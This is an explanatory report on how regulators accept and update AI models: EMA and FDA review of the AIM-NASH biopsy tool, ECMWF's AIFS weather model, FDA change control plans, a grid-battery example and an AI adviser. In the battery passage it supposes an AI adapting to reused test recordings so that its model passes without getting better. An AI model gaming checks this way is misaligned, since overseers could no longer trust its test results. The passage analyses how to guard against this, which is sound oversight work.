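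The pathologist's review is a limited safeguard. Under the accepted procedure, a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one point still accepts its score, and the slide goes to a second reader only if they differ by two points. Yet a one-point change can decide whether a patient counts as improved. If the tool scored every biopsy a point too high, the error would mostly cancel out when biopsies from before and after treatment were compared. But if a drug changed the tissue's appearance in a way that caused scoring errors only after treatment, the drug could seem better or worse than it is.

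EMA reports that pathologists rejected a negligible number of scores. That could mean the scores are good, or that pathologists rarely challenge them. EMA recommends that drug developers check whether their results depend on who scored the rejected slides. FDA gives pathologists full responsibility for the final interpretation, but that does not ensure that they notice errors.

EMA's opinion is valid only for the locked version of the tool. A major change may require a new qualification, and EMA has no procedure for amending an existing one. Drug companies must instead document even minor changes when they apply for approval of a drug tested with the tool. EMA warns that several major changes could make this impractical.

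### A learned weather model

AIFS is the closest of the three to a world model. It is a neural network that predicts how the atmosphere will change, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, decided when to rely on the model, which fits the defence sense of accreditation, but ECMWF had also built it.

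ECMWF ran AIFS as a trial four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts. It put the model into regular operation on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). By then the trial had produced roughly 2,000 sets of forecasts, which anyone could compare with later observations. The trial covered most of two winters but only one summer, so it provided less evidence about heatwaves than the total suggests.

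ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. However, the first operational version had a problem with its precipitation forecasts, which ECMWF corrected six months later. Good average scores in a long public trial had not guaranteed that every output was fit for use.

A less useful forecast can get a better average score. Lang and Magnusson (2025) note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation of learned weather models tends to produce forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and none on the other. If a forecast gives 10 mm for both towns, its squared errors always total 10² + 10² = 200. If it gives 20 mm for one town and none for the other, the total is 0 half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, for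 an average of 400. The smooth forecast scores better, but a flood service that acts at 15 mm would never issue a warning based on it. The authority therefore has to choose a score that matches the intended use.

A set of forecasts can represent this uncertainty better. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version of AIFS that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, so about half could put the storm over one town and the rest over the other. ECMWF (2025) reports gains of up to 20% for this version too, though it runs at a lower resolution than its physics-based counterpart.

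Both versions run beside the physics-based system, so forecasters can check them against it and fall back on it. The learned and physics-based systems are not fully independent. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) explains that most learned weather models depend on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and on the physics-based system's analysis of current conditions. If that analysis misplaces a storm, both forecasts can go wrong. Turning off the physics-based system to save money could leave the learned model without its usual starting data.

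ECMWF replaces the model in numbered releases. According to ECMWF, version 2 of both the single forecast and the set of 51 forecasts went into use on 12 May 2026. ECMWF can run each new version on past dates before putting it into use, then check its live forecasts against observations within days.

### Accepting future versions in advance

The FDA has a way to approve some changes to a medical device before anyone makes them, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

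1. A description of the planned changes, which should be few, specific and possible to test.
2. A protocol for making each change, with rules for data, retraining, testing and release, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out of the device. Departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts.

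Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also checked that the update did not perform worse for particular groups of patients.

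Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using them.

European law has a similar exception. A substantial change to a high-risk AI system normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change at the initial assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't state how detailed that description must be.

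### A model that changes every day

The FDA's guidance does not rule out daily changes. Manufacturers must state how often they expect to update a device, which can range from once a year or less to continuous learning. The FDA will also consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an update plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unlimited replacement of the model.

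For the grid battery, an authority could agree on a range of conditions and require a proof that covers all of it. The earlier cautious proof limited the heat to 50 kW and held for any cooling rate from 5 to 10 kW per degree in air up to 40 °C. If the AI's estimate of the cooling rate changes from 9.1 to 8.9 kW per degree, the proof still holds, the limit stays at 50 kW, and nobody needs to make a new decision. The owner could still use the daily estimate to plan maintenance or predict the battery's temperature.

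If the AI used its new cooling estimate of exactly 9 kW per degree to relax the limit, the limit would rise to 9 × (50 − 40) = 90 kW. The battery's safety would then depend on that morning's estimate, which a fan failure in the afternoon could make wrong. An authority might reasonably allow automatic changes that tighten the limit but require a person to approve any that loosen it.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan lets each version be up to 0.01 °C less accurate than the one before. After a year of daily updates, the model could be 3.65 °C less accurate without failing a comparison. To guard against this, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest one.

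Frequent testing creates a statistical problem too. A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row by luck. With 365 versions a year, some bad ones could easily pass. To keep the chance of accepting any bad version in a year below 5%, the authority would need each version to pass about 885 tests without an error.

A computer could run those tests on stored recordings in minutes. But if the authority reuses the same recordings every day, an AI that learns each time whether its model passed can gradually adapt to the test without getting better at predicting the battery. The calculation above assumes that this doesn't happen. The authority could keep the recordings secret, report as little as possible about failures and regularly add new measurements. But a battery produces only one day of new data per day, so the authority would still have to wait for those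 measurements.

A change control plan is least suitable when the AI proposes changing what the model contains. Adding dust on the fans as a cause of overheating might improve the model, but nobody could have specified the right tests for it before knowing the AI would propose it. Such a change should go to the authority as a new model. The battery can keep running under the old limit in the meantime, unless the new cause means the old limit is unsafe.

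### What an open-ended setting would lack

The accepted models share several advantages that would be hard to reproduce in an open-ended setting. Consider an AI-built model of how an AI adviser affects the millions of people who use it:

| | ACAS X | AIM-NASH | AIFS | Model of an AI adviser's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Vertical advice when aircraft come too close | Four scores in trials for one disease | Forecasts of specified weather variables | People may ask about almost anything |
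| Fixed version | A published standard | A locked model | Numbered releases | Possible, but people's behaviour keeps changing |
| Available ground truth | Known physics, but few real near-collisions | Agreement among experts | Observations within days | Slow, disputed and often missing |
| Fallback | Air traffic control acts first, and a pilot flies the aircraft | A pathologist, with a second reader for large disagreements | A physics-based forecast | Withdrawing the adviser, which may come too late |

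Developers could easily freeze the model of the adviser, but this would help less than it does with a biopsy tool like AIM-NASH, because scoring a liver does not change it. People may ask different questions and trust the answers more once they are used to the adviser, so a frozen model that was accurate when the authority accepted it could become wrong.

Ground truth is the hardest to replace. If the adviser tells someone to leave a job, researchers may need years to learn how it turned out, and they can never observe what would have happened to that person without the advice. Experiments that give different advice to similar groups can estimate the average effect, but they cannot cover every subject people ask about, and testing some dangerous advice would be unethical. Expert agreement worked for AIM-NASH because pathologists already had a scoring system, but no comparable system exists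 for judging whether a population is better off.

The lack of ground truth also weakens the fallback. ECMWF can turn to its other forecasts when observations show that AIFS is wrong. An authority could suspend the adviser just as quickly, but only after noticing the harm, and suspension would not undo decisions people had already made.

A developer could recover some of these advantages by narrowing the use. An adviser that only reminds patients to take a prescribed medicine has few possible actions, pharmacy records to check against and a pharmacist who can take over. An authority could assess a model of that adviser much as EMA assessed AIM-NASH, but that acceptance would not extend to an adviser that also answers questions about money, relationships and work.
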